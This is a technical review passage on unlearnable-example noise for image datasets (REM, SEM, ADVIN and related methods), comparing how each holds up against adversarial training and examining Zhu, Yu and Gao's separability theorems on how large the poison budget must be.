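For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the nested problem has an exact solution. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $m=y\,w\cdot x$ be the margin on the clean image, and let the loss be $\varphi(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which falls as the margin grows. The best noise raises the margin by $\varepsilon_p\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst perturbation then lowers it by $\varepsilon_a\|w\|_1$. The resulting loss is

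$$\varphi\big(m+(\varepsilon_p-\varepsilon_a)\|w\|_1\big).$$

Suppose an image has a margin of 0 and the weights have $\|w\|_1=100$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The image's clean loss is 0.69. Noise of 8/255 lowers the loss to 0.04 under standard training and to 0.19 under adversarial training at 4/255. Under adversarial training at 8/255, the same noise leaves the loss at 0.69.

The inequality doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that noise with $\varepsilon_p\le\hat\varepsilon_a$ "could not suppress any learnable knowledge", even under standard training. In the linear example, the best noise moves every value in the direction that lowers the loss given its weight, whatever training budget the protector expects. Noise built for a training budget of 8/255 is therefore identical to noise built for a budget of zero, and it cuts the ordinary loss from 0.69 to 0.04.

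The inequality also does not prove that adversarial training at equal budgets succeeds. It compares two losses of one model with fixed weights and does not determine which weights training will produce. If training never reaches a low adversarial loss, the loss on the original examples may be high too.

A noise budget larger than the training budget doesn't guarantee protection either, since EM noise failed with twice the training budget. Fu and colleagues relied on experiments, but later theorems address how much larger the noise budget must be.

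### How well REM holds up

Fu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a poison budget of 8/255 for each type of noise. The last three columns show REM noise built for different adversarial-training budgets.

| Training budget | Clean reference (%) | EM (%) | REM for 2/255 (%) | REM for 3/255 (%) | REM for 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
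| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 brings a model trained on EM-poisoned data to within a point of the clean reference accuracy, but leaves one trained on data with REM noise built for that budget 41 points short. By the half-of-reference standard, this REM noise blocks learning at training budgets up to 3/255. At 4/255, the model reaches 48.16% accuracy, slightly above the 44.8% threshold.

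The protector has to guess the training budget in advance, and guessing too low weakens the protection more than guessing too high. REM built for 2/255 lets accuracy reach 75.14% when the trainer uses 4/255. Guessing too high also has a drawback, since REM built for 4/255 is weaker than EM under standard training. Fu and colleagues recommend building REM for half the poison budget, which here is 4/255. In their CIFAR-10 results, 3/255 works slightly better, giving lower accuracy in every row. The recommended setting does better on CIFAR-100, where training at 4/255 reaches 27.10% accuracy against REM built for 4/255 and 41.43% against REM built for 3/255.

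EM is even more fragile on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training at just 1/255 brings accuracy back to 71.47%, compared with 71.90% on clean data. REM built for 4/255 limits CIFAR-100 accuracy to 14.15% at a training budget of 2/255 and 27.10% at 4/255, compared with 68.91% and 64.50% on clean data. On the ImageNet subset, it limits accuracy to 29.40% and 41.66% at the same two budgets, compared with 72.52% and 66.62% on clean data. So when the training budget is half the poison budget, REM blocks learning on CIFAR-100 but only partly blocks it on the other two datasets.

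Without the averaging over transformations, REM gives no protection against adversarial training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.76% at a training budget of 2/255 and 89.41% at 4/255, practically the same as on clean data. Fu and colleagues say that ordinary data augmentation can defeat such noise. However, they used augmentation in every experiment, and under standard training the noise made without averaging still kept accuracy down to 18.55%, lower than with averaging. Evidently, only augmentation and adversarial training together defeat the noise.

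Larger budgets help the protector even if the ratio stays the same. With poison at 16/255 and training at 8/255, REM built for 8/255 leaves 36.37% accuracy, or 43% of the clean reference. With both budgets halved, accuracy was 54% of the clean reference. EM shows the effect more clearly. When the poison budget is four times the training budget, EM of 8/255 leaves 71.43% accuracy and EM of 16/255 leaves 41.95%. A protector can therefore increase resistance by adding more noise, but 16/255 is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

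### The source model matters more than the noise search

REM uses adversarial perturbations twice, once in the search for the noise and once in training the source model. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested which use makes the noise robust by removing each in turn. The tests used CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 8/255 and an adversarial-training budget of 4/255.

| Perturbation in the noise search | Perturbation in training the source model | Accuracy (%) | Time (hours) |
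|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (REM) | Adversarial | 46.72 | 22 |
| Adversarial | None | 88.28 | 15 |
| None | Adversarial | 37.90 | 6 |
| Random (SEM) | Adversarial | 30.26 | 6 |

The protection disappears if the source model is not adversarially trained, but it improves if the noise search leaves out adversarial perturbations. The linear example suggests why. For a fixed linear model, the best noise is the same with or without an adversary, so the adversary can affect the noise only by changing the weights.

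Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that noise trained against the worst perturbation overfits to a narrow range of perturbations. Their stable error-minimising noise (SEM) therefore replaces the worst perturbation in the search with a random one, drawn uniformly from a range as large as the expected training budget. Drawing a random perturbation also takes much less computation than running ten PGD steps.

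They also support this with correlations between robustness and protection. They saved the source model and the noise at various stages of REM's training and scored each for robustness. A source model scored well if new noise could keep its adversarial loss low, and noise scored well if a newly trained model could reach a low adversarial loss on it. Protection rose strongly with the model's score and fell moderately with the noise's score. Both scores can drift during training, so the correlations alone would be weak evidence. The removal experiment is more convincing because it changes one thing at a time.

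SEM also depends on the protector's guess of the training budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues write that protection drops "slightly" when the random range doesn't match the training budget, but some of their drops are large. Against training at 4/255, a range of 4/255 leaves 31.92% accuracy, a range of 2/255 leaves 35.63% and a range of 3/255 leaves 62.09%. There is no obvious reason for 3/255 to do so much worse than the ranges on either side of it. The most likely explanation is that the quality of the noise varies between runs.

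The trainer can recover some accuracy by stopping early. The gain was about four points when the validation set contained only SEM-treated images. With enough clean images in the validation set, accuracy rose as high as 57.48%, still well below the clean reference of 89.51%.

A test on photographs of ten people was less informative. At a training budget of 4/255, accuracy was 11.11% with SEM and 11.48% with REM. But EM also kept it down to 19.72%, and accuracy with clean data was only 50.56%, so adversarial training had little chance of overcoming any of the three on this small dataset.

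### A dispute about how REM trains its source model

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, also trace the protection to the source model, and argue that REM's source model isn't robust at all. They reason that REM updates that model's weights on essentially the same inputs as EM, because the noise is larger than the perturbation.

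That is hard to reconcile with REM's algorithm, which updates the weights on images at their worst perturbation, exactly as adversarial training does. It also conflicts with the results of Liu, Xu and colleagues. Removing the perturbations raised accuracy from 46.72% to 88.28%, which would not have happened if they made so little difference to the source model.

The method of Fang and colleagues works well all the same. It first finds noise that lowers the source model's ordinary loss, with no adversary in the search, and then trains the source model adversarially on the noisy images. This is nearly the arrangement that gave Liu, Xu and colleagues 37.90%. The main addition is a penalty on the source model,

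$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_\theta(x)_k-\frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $f_\theta(x)_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for the clean image $x$. The penalty is zero when the model gives every class the same probability. It pushes the source model to resemble what the protector wants the trainer to end up with, a model that can only guess on clean images.

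The next table compares the three noises for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each noise has a poison budget of 8/255 and was built for adversarial training with a budget of 4/255.

| Training budget | REM (%) | SEM (%) | Fang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 27.09 | 10.52 | 12.71 |
| 1/255 | 28.21 | 12.16 | 14.71 |
| 2/255 | 30.69 | 21.68 | 15.38 |
| 3/255 | 35.80 | 23.43 | 15.51 |
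| 4/255 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 |

SEM and the noise of Fang and colleagues both block learning at every budget in the table. On the ImageNet subset at 4/255, SEM still blocks learning only partially, leaving 37.82% accuracy, while the noise of Fang and colleagues leaves 31.64%, just under half the clean reference. The three methods are closer together on CIFAR-100, where accuracy is 27.10% with REM, 20.25% with SEM and 23.00% with the noise of Fang and colleagues.

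### What happens on other networks

In all these tests, the source model and the trained network were both ResNet-18s, but a protector can't count on the two matching. The next results are for several other networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with the same noises, still made with a ResNet-18.

| Trained network | Clean reference (%) | REM (%) | SEM (%) | Fang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
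| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 65.23 | 44.37 | 37.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79 | 40.65 | 28.89 | 19.30 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21 | 48.39 | 31.42 | 18.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 81.48 | 77.85 | 72.42 |

The noise carries over well to other networks in the ResNet family, less well to VGG-16 and hardly at all to DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet-121 trained on REM reaches 54.48% accuracy, slightly above its clean reference of 53.73%. SEM also fails against VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where the network reaches 57.11%, almost the same as its clean reference of 57.14%.

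Fu and colleagues suggest that the exception may partly reflect DenseNet-121's own weakness, since it does worse than the other networks on clean data. But a mismatch between the source model and the trained network also explains at least part of the failure. When Fang and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 as the source model for REM, adversarial training of a DenseNet-121 reached only 60.51% accuracy. Switching the source model doesn't solve the protector's problem, because the other four networks still reached between 66% and 72% with the DenseNet-based noise.

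This is a serious weakness, because a trainer who tries several networks on REM-treated images can pick DenseNet-121 and get 81.48% accuracy, about eight points below what a ResNet-18 achieves on clean images. The trainer would need only a small number of clean test images to know which network to keep.

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested both noises over three random seeds, using default adversarial-training settings. A ResNet-18 reached 59.12% accuracy on REM and 32.43% on SEM, a gap much larger than the standard deviations of 2.40 and 1.12 points. SEM's advantage disappeared on a VGG-19, which reached 63.54% on REM and 65.03% on SEM. Zhu and colleagues also confirm that both noises work when the adversarial-training budget is half the poison budget, but find that both fail when it is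 larger.

### Pushing every class towards a fixed wrong one

REM and its successors lower the loss for the correct label. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) instead uses noise that puts features of a wrong class into the images, as Fowl and colleagues had done. This noise, ADVIN, differs from the earlier poisons in where the features come from and how the protector chooses the wrong class.

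The features have to be robust, because adversarial training discards the non-robust features that a standard source model relies on heavily. Wang, Wang and Wang made adversarial-example poisons from two source models, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They adversarially trained new networks on the poisoned data and measured accuracy on attacked test images. Poisons from the standard model barely changed this accuracy, while those from the adversarially trained model cut it from about 50% to about 30%.

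The wrong class also has to be the same for every image with a given label. Wang, Wang and Wang compared five ways of choosing it. The two that gave each label a fixed wrong class worked. Choosing a random class, the least likely class or the most easily confused class failed, because these vary from image to image and so don't tie a feature to a label. A fixed class isn't sufficient by itself. Tao and colleagues' P1 poison also used a fixed class, but its features came from a standard model, and adversarial training at an equal budget restored learning.

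ADVIN adds a further step because an adversarially trained source model has learned from clean images, whereas the trainer's network will start from random weights and see only poisoned ones. The protector therefore also starts the source model from random weights, then alternates between adding noise that makes it predict the wrong class and adversarially training it to predict that class on the noisy images. The process stops when the source model assigns 99% of the noisy images to their intended wrong classes, usually within a single pass through the data. The protector then releases the images with their correct labels.

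The poison budget in these experiments is 32/255, four times the usual limit. Wang, Wang and Wang show that people can still recognise the pictures, which is a weaker requirement than the noise going unnoticed. They trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images at five adversarial-training budgets.

| Training budget | Poison budget ÷ training budget | Clean reference (%) | Trained on ADVIN (%) |
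|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16 | 92.62 | 18.05 |
| 4/255 | 8 | 90.17 | 22.16 |
| 8/255 | 4 | 85.14 | 56.52 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 67.94 | 67.36 |
| 32/255 | 1 | 34.50 | 32.53 |

ADVIN blocks learning when its budget is eight times the trainer's, but only partly blocks it at four times. At twice the trainer's budget, it has no measurable effect beyond the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. REM is slower than ADVIN but limits learning with less noise. With a poison budget of 16/255 against training at 8/255, REM held accuracy to 36.37%, and the clean references for the ADVIN and REM experiments are almost the same.

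However, the comparison with the clean reference understates how much such large noise helps a protector. The trainer's best result in the table is 67.36%, at a training budget of 16/255, while the same network reaches 94.60% with standard training on clean images.

The results vary on other data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training at 8/255 reached 63.88% accuracy with ADVIN noise and 58.54% with EM noise at the same poison budget, so EM, the older noise, was slightly more effective. On photographs of ten people, ADVIN reduced accuracy from 81.34% to 40.82%. Filling only a 16-by-16 patch of each CIFAR-10 image with noise reduced accuracy to 44.16%, compared with 56.52% when the noise covered the whole image. A full-image method could have produced the same patch by leaving the rest of the image unchanged, so the procedure doesn't find the most harmful noise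 within its budget.

### Extra noise outside the stated budget

The latest design also relies on changing the image by more than its stated budget of 8/255. Wang, Zhang and colleagues start with sample-wise noise that moves each image towards a fixed wrong class. They then shift the red, green and blue levels of the whole image by the same amounts for every image in a class. This colour shift comes on top of the 8/255, and measures of visual similarity limit its size.

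Under adversarial training with default settings, a ResNet-18 reached 24.41% accuracy on data with the combined noise, 77.50% with the sample-wise noise alone, and 28.96% with the colour shift alone. Nearly all the resistance thus comes from the colour shift, which the 8/255 limit doesn't cover. Comparing the combined noise with REM or SEM at "8/255" is misleading because the combined noise in effect uses a larger poison budget.

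## How far the poison budget must exceed the training budget

REM withstands adversarial training when its budget is twice the trainer's, and ADVIN when it is about eight times, but better noise might work with a smaller budget. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) looked for a rule that doesn't depend on how the protector makes the noise. Proving whether a deep network will learn is too hard, so they asked instead how large the poison budget must be before some noise lets a linear classifier correctly label every image that adversarial training could produce.

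### Separating everything the trainer can reach

Let $S'$ be the released dataset. Zhu, Yu and Gao define its adversarial training set as

$$\mathcal B_\infty(S',\varepsilon_a)=\{(x'+\delta,\,y):\ (x',y)\in S',\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a\}.$$

The set contains every point within the training budget of each released image, labeled the same as that image. PGD visits only a few of these points, but a result about the whole set holds for any search the trainer runs.

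A linear classifier gives each class $k$ a score $w_k\cdot z+b_k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. A dataset is linearly separable if one such classifier labels every point correctly. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) studies this property for two classes, calling it robust separability, and shows that when it holds, a linear model can bring its adversarial training loss to zero. If the noise alone makes the adversarial training set separable, a linear model can reach zero loss by using the noise and ignoring the picture.

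Clean photographs are far from linearly separable. A linear model trained by Zhu, Yu and Gao correctly labelled only 46.53% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 31.71% of the CIFAR-100 training images. These figures are lower bounds on what they call the linear separability rate, the best accuracy that any linear classifier could reach on a dataset. Zhu, Miao and colleagues got a slightly higher figure for CIFAR-10, 47.99%.

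### Why random patterns separate the classes

The protector doesn't need to optimise anything to make data separable. For each class $k$, draw a pattern $v_k=s\,a_k$, where $a_k$ is a list of $d$ random signs and $s$ is the noise size, and add it to every image of that class. Then use the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. An image $x$ of class $y$ gets the score

$$v_k\cdot(x+v_y)=v_k\cdot x+v_k\cdot v_y$$

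for class $k$. When $k=y$, the pattern meets itself and contributes $ds^2$. When $k$ is a different class, the product $v_k\cdot v_y$ is a sum of $d$ random terms that mostly cancel, and its typical size is only $\sqrt d\,s^2$. The image's own contribution $v_k\cdot x$ also mostly cancels, because the signs of the pattern have nothing to do with the picture.

On CIFAR-10, where $d=3{,}072$, noise of 8/255 gives the matching pattern a score of 3.02. A mismatched pattern typically adds or subtracts about 0.05, and a mid-grey image about 0.87. The matching score grows in proportion to $d$ and the other two in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the classes separate more easily as images get larger.

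Theorem 4.1 of Zhu, Yu and Gao makes this exact. For $N$ images with pixel values between 0 and 1, in $C$ classes, the poisoned dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-ds^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The proof shows that, with this probability, no image contributes more than $ds^2/3$ to any score and no mismatched pattern contributes more than $ds^2/4$. The right class then scores above $\tfrac{8}{12}ds^2$ and every wrong class below $\tfrac{7}{12}ds^2$. The factor $NC$ appears because the bound must hold for every pair of image and class.

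For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the formula gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The number first becomes positive at a noise size of about 0.28, or 73/255. But when Zhu, Yu and Gao tried the construction on the real images at 8/255, the classifier built from the random patterns correctly labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 training images.

### The additive rule

Suppose that patterns of size $s$ separate the data before the trainer perturbs anything. Theorem 6.3 says that a poison budget of

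$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_a+s$$

is enough to make the whole adversarial training set separable. The quantity $s$ is the separability surplus.

To prove it, the protector keeps the signs of each pattern and raises its size from $s$ to $s+\varepsilon_a$. The classifier keeps its old weights $v_k$. After the trainer adds a perturbation $\delta$, the right class $y$ leads a rival class $k$ by

$$(v_y-v_k)\cdot(x+v_y)\;+\;(v_y-v_k)\cdot(\varepsilon_a a_y+\delta).$$

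The part before the plus sign is the lead without a trainer, which is positive by assumption. The rest can be checked one pixel value at a time. Where the patterns of $y$ and $k$ have the same sign, $v_y-v_k$ is zero, so neither the extra noise nor the perturbation affects the lead. Where the signs differ, the extra noise adds exactly $2s\varepsilon_a$ to the lead, and the worst perturbation removes the same amount. The trainer can therefore cancel the extra noise but do no more, so the right class stays ahead.

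For example, suppose the surplus is 8/255 and the trainer's budget is 4/255. If the protector moves a pixel value from 120 to 132, the trainer can pull it back only to 128. That is still 8 above the original value, which is the full shift the classifier needs.

The argument applies to each image separately, so it still covers 49,963 images. If the protector uses random patterns of 12/255, the same linear classifier correctly labels those images at every point within 4/255. With patterns of 16/255, it does so within 8/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao use this to explain why adversarial training at 8/255 can fail against a poison only twice as large. Fu and colleagues' REM blocked learning at those budgets, which is consistent with the explanation.

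Conversely, noise of any kind needs at least some surplus. Suppose that noise within $\varepsilon_p$ has made the adversarial training set separable. The trainer can shrink each noise value towards zero by up to $\varepsilon_a$, which leaves at most $\varepsilon_p-\varepsilon_a$. These reduced images belong to the set, so a classifier that separates the set labels them correctly too. Noise of size $\varepsilon_p-\varepsilon_a$ must therefore be enough to separate the original data. If the budgets are equal, no noise is left, so the clean images would have to be separable already. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' risk bound. Zhu, Yu and Gao rely on this converse to interpret their experiments but don't prove it.

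Theorem 6.3 is stated for any separable poisoned dataset, but its proof covers only class-wise patterns in which every value has the same magnitude. The broader statement is true for two classes, because the protector can align the extra noise with the signs of the classifier's weights. It can fail for three. For example, three one-pixel images from different classes, all with the value 0.5, become separable after shifts of $-0.01$, $0$ and $+0.01$. Against a trainer with a budget of 0.1, the rule gives a poison budget of 0.11. But the trainer can move each image by 0.1 in either direction, so each covers an interval of width 0.2. To keep the three intervals from overlapping, the outer images must be more than 0.4 apart, which means shifting at least one of them by more than 0.2. The additive rule is therefore only a guide for sample-wise noise such as EM on ten classes.

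### The fourfold rule and the noise it requires

Theorem 6.2 gives a rule in the form of a ratio. If

$$e^{-d\varepsilon_a^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC},$$

then class-wise noise of size at most $4\varepsilon_a$ exists that makes the adversarial training set linearly separable.

The fourfold rule is weaker than the additive rule, which implies it whenever the surplus is at most $3\varepsilon_a$, since $\varepsilon_a+3\varepsilon_a=4\varepsilon_a$. The condition of Theorem 6.2 always ensures this bound on the surplus, because setting $s=3\varepsilon_a$ in Theorem 4.1 turns the exponent $ds^2/18$ into $d\varepsilon_a^2/2$, four times the exponent required by Theorem 6.2.

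The surplus of the poison budget over the training budget matters, rather than their ratio. If the protector needs a surplus of 8/255, the poison budget must be five times the training budget when the trainer uses 2/255, three times at 4/255, twice at 8/255 and one and a half times at 16/255. Doubling both budgets also doubles the surplus, which could explain why larger budgets helped REM even when the ratio stayed the same.

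The condition in Theorem 6.2 sets a minimum for the training budget, which seems odd until one remembers that the noise grows with it. For CIFAR-10, $2NC$ is one million and the term $e^{-d/50}$ is negligible, so

$$\varepsilon_a\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(10^6)}{3072}}\approx0.19,$$

or 48/255. The poison budget is then about 0.76, or 193/255, which anyone would notice. It isn't even possible to add such noise to a real image in full. To have room for a shift of 0.76 in both directions, a pixel value would have to be below 0.24 and above 0.76 at once. The theorems ignore this limit on pixel values, and clipping the image back to the valid range would destroy part of the pattern.

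Full-size ImageNet images have 150,528 values, which greatly helps the protector, although the 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes make protection harder. The training budget has to be at least 9/255 and the poison budget 35/255, about twice the usual limit for ImageNet.

Part of this size comes from loose constants. A linear classifier can subtract mid-grey from every pixel value before applying its weights, which puts the values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Only the difference between two scores matters, and a standard Chernoff bound on that difference shows that the chance of a given rival class scoring higher than a given image's own class is at most about $e^{-ds^2}$. Suitable patterns therefore exist when $N(C-1)e^{-ds^2}$ is below one. The last column of the table uses this bound.

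| Dataset | Smallest training budget in Theorem 6.2 | Poison budget at that point | Surplus from Theorem 4.1 | Surplus from the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48/255 | 193/255 | 73/255 | 17/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52/255 | 209/255 | 78/255 | 18/255 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 8/255 | 31/255 | 12/255 | 3/255 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 9/255 | 35/255 | 13/255 | 3/255 |

With the tighter bound, a poison budget of about 7/255 is enough on ImageNet against training at 4/255, if clipping is ignored. On CIFAR-10, the poison budget would have to be 21/255 against the same training budget. Zhu, Yu and Gao base their explanations on a smaller surplus of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is supported by the measured 49,963 images, not by a proof.

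### How well the surplus predicts accuracy

Zhu, Yu and Gao measured how separable CIFAR-10 became under sample-wise EM, sample-wise REM and Region-16 noise, each at several sizes. Region-16 is class-wise noise that divides the image into 16 regions and shifts all the values in a region together. They prove a version of Theorem 4.1 for such noise, in which the number of regions replaces $d$. With only 16 regions the formula gives no guarantee at any noise size, yet at 8/255 a trained linear model labelled 99.87% of the images correctly.

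They also trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on each kind of noise at 8/255, leaving out random crops and flips to stay close to the theorems. The table lists each training budget with its surplus, which is 8/255 minus that budget. "Separable" means the share of training images that a linear model labels correctly when the noise is only as large as the surplus.

| Training budget | Surplus | EM: separable (%) | EM: accuracy (%) | Region-16: separable (%) | Region-16: accuracy (%) | REM: separable (%) | REM: accuracy (%) |
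|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/255 | 99.99 | 10.09 | 99.87 | 19.86 | 78.49 | 25.30 |
| 2/255 | 6/255 | 99.97 | 10.13 | 99.65 | 29.57 | 74.62 | 28.50 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 99.87 | 69.92 | 98.32 | 72.13 | 69.03 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 2/255 | 93.15 | 76.53 | 89.06 | 77.03 | 61.29 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 46.53 | 72.13 | 46.53 | 72.65 | 46.53 | 72.19 |

Zhu, Yu and Gao don't report adversarial training on clean images without augmentation, so these figures have no clean baseline. But at 6/255 and 8/255, the results for all three kinds of noise are within about half a point of one another, which suggests that little of the noise's effect remains.

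They read the table as support for their theorems. At a training budget of 2/255, a quarter of the poison budget, accuracy stays below 30% for all three, as the fourfold rule would suggest. But none of the training budgets in the table meets the condition of Theorem 6.2, so the results match the fourfold ratio without testing the theorem. They attribute the recovery in accuracy at 6/255 to the poison budget exceeding the training budget by only 2/255, which is too little to make the data fully separable.

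The figures for EM don't fit that explanation well. A surplus of 4/255 leaves 99.87% of the images separable, almost as many as a surplus of 6/255, yet accuracy is 69.92% at the smaller surplus and 10.13% at the larger. Most of the rise comes between training budgets of 3/255, where accuracy is only 18.64%, and 4/255. Region-16 behaves similarly. EM accuracy on CIFAR-100 also jumps there, from 17.87% to 47.10%. REM fits the explanation even less well. It never makes even 80% of CIFAR-10 separable, but it is the only one of the three that keeps accuracy below 50% at a training budget of 4/255.

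The theorems allow for this because they establish only that some noise within the budget makes the adversarial training set separable, not that any given noise does. The additive rule needs noise whose extra size lies along the signs of the class patterns. There is no reason to expect EM noise at 8/255 to consist of separable noise of 4/255 plus another 4/255 aligned with those signs. The separability rates also come from weaker noise without adversarial training. Zhu, Yu and Gao did not measure how separable the adversarial training set itself was.

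A method can fail even when its poison budget is much larger than the training budget. ADVIN failed at a poison budget of 32/255 against training at 16/255, although by the additive rule, random patterns of 24/255 would have made nearly all of that adversarial training set separable.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues compared a wider range of noises with a poison budget of 8/255 on a ResNet-18, this time with ordinary augmentation. These included TUE, designed to transfer between training methods; NTGA, which uses a theoretical approximation of very wide networks; and GUE, which models the contest between protector and trainer as a game. Their own method, MI-UE, makes the network's internal representations of a class as similar as possible. The separability column gives the accuracy of a linear model on the poisoned training images.

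| Noise | Separable at 8/255 (%) | Accuracy, training at 2/255 (%) | Training at 4/255 (%) | Training at 6/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.99 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 |
| TUE | 100.0 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 86.07 |
| NTGA | 95.02 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 |
| GUE | 99.63 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 |
| MI-UE | 99.91 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 |
| REM | 81.46 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 |
| SEM | 83.01 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 |

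When the poison budget is the same four times the training budget, accuracy ranges from 17% to the clean reference, depending on the poisoning method. TUE makes every training image separable under standard training, but adversarial training at 2/255 removes its effect entirely. MI-UE makes the images about as separable, and it blocks learning at both 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, where the poison budget exceeds the training budget by only 2/255, MI-UE still holds accuracy to about half the clean reference. Zhu, Yu and Gao thought this surplus was too small when they explained why training at 6/255 works.

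Data augmentation also affects how well the poison works. Against adversarial training at 2/255, EM held accuracy to 10.13% without augmentation, but Fu and colleagues and Zhu, Miao and colleagues each measured more than 50% with it. Zhu, Yu and Gao's adversarial training set contains no crops or flips, and they observe that augmentation easily breaks linear separability, so their accuracy table probably overstates the protection.

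The effect of a training budget also depends on how well the trainer searches for perturbations within it. Zhu, Yu and Gao compared adversarial training using single-step and ten-step PGD. Against EM at a training budget of 6/255, accuracy was 23.70% with one step and 76.53% with ten. The results were close only at 8/255, with 70.78% for one step and 72.13% for ten. Zhu, Yu and Gao conclude that a few steps are enough to destroy the linear features in the noise, but that doesn't explain the gap at 6/255. For a linear model with two classes, a single full-sized step already finds the worst perturbation, so further steps would gain nothing. Either the trained network was not behaving like a linear model, or single-step training went wrong for some other reason.

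### The lower bound on the noise

Theorem 6.4 approaches the question from below and asks how little noise could make a dataset separable. It uses the hinge loss, which penalises a classifier whenever a wrong class comes within one point of the right class's score:

$$L(x,y)=\sum_{j\ne y}\max\big(0,\ w_j\cdot x+b_j-w_y\cdot x-b_y+1\big).$$

Suppose that a linear classifier has an average loss of at least $\mu_1$ on the clean images. Suppose also that its average loss on the poisoned images, plus the size of its weights, is at most $\mu_2$. The size of the weights here is the largest sum of absolute weights for any one class. If $\mu_1>\mu_2$, then some image carries noise of at least

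$$\max_i\|\delta_i\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{\mu_1}{2\mu_2(C-1)}.$$

Noise of a given size can change the difference between two scores by at most that size times the classifier's weights involved, so if the weights are small and the noise lowers the loss a lot, the noise must be large. The theorem has to account for the weights because multiplying them all by a thousand could let even a tiny amount of noise lower the loss a lot.

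Zhu, Yu and Gao give no values for $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, but the condition $\mu_1>\mu_2$ makes the bound larger than $1/(2(C-1))$. With ten classes that is $1/18$, or about 14/255. The theorem can therefore apply on CIFAR-10 only to noise above about 14/255, and no linear classifier meets its conditions for noise of 8/255. Yet EM noise of 8/255 makes 99.99% of CIFAR-10 linearly separable, so the linear model that separates it must have weights too large for the theorem to cover.

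Theorem 6.4 is thus no evidence that 2/255 is too little noise to make CIFAR-10 separable, although Zhu, Yu and Gao cite it as such. The measured results of 93.15% for EM and 89.06% for Region-16 at that size do support the claim, though some other noise of 2/255 might do better. With more classes, the theorem is less restrictive but also less informative. For CIFAR-100, its condition implies a bound of only about 1.3/255.

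### Whether separable data stops a network from learning

All these rules concern separability, meaning whether a linear classifier could label the set by its noise. To draw conclusions about accuracy from them, one must also show that a deep network trained on a separable set will fail on clean images. Zhu, Yu and Gao write that adversarial training "will malfunction" once the set is separable, and they offer evidence for this but not a proof.

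The evidence comes partly from other researchers' earlier finding that networks learn roughly linear functions first, and partly from the paper's own experiment, which compared a network's output for a blend of two images with the same blend of its outputs for each image. The two agree exactly for a linear function. The mean squared difference was 0.0189 for a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 for one trained on class-wise EM, so the poisoned network was evidently much closer to linear. But the experiment tested only one kind of noise, and it doesn't show that every separable dataset would have the same effect on every network.

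Other results in the same paper show that separability alone doesn't always prevent learning. Random class-wise noise of 8/255 makes CIFAR-10 completely separable, and standard training on it leaves a ResNet-18 at 11.02% accuracy. But a DenseNet-121 trained on the same images reaches 80.63%, and a vision transformer 55.71%. On CIFAR-100, where a linear model correctly labels 99.86% of the images with such noise, even the ResNet-18 reaches 53.59%. Early stopping also helps: with the best of four learning rates, the ResNet-18 peaked at 79.30% on CIFAR-10 during training.

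Noise aimed directly at linear classifiers also doesn't hold up especially well against adversarial training. Liu and colleagues built such noise using only linear classifiers, and adversarial training at 2/255 brought accuracy back to 78.15%, compared with 88.31% on clean images. At 4/255, the gap was only three points.

Separability is also not necessary for data to be unlearnable. REM blocks learning under standard training although a linear model labels only 78.49% of the images correctly. The clearest case is autoregressive noise (AR), in which a fixed rule computes each value from its neighbours. A linear model labels 46.96% of AR-treated CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the same as for clean images, but a ResNet-18 trained on them scores 17.18%. When *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) tested the noise without the images, a linear model could fit only 39.58% of the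 AR noise, but almost all of the noise from the other datasets tested. In the published version of their paper, Zhu, Yu and Gao describe separability as "a sufficient but not necessary condition" for unlearnable data. The DenseNet-121 result contradicts the claim that it is sufficient.

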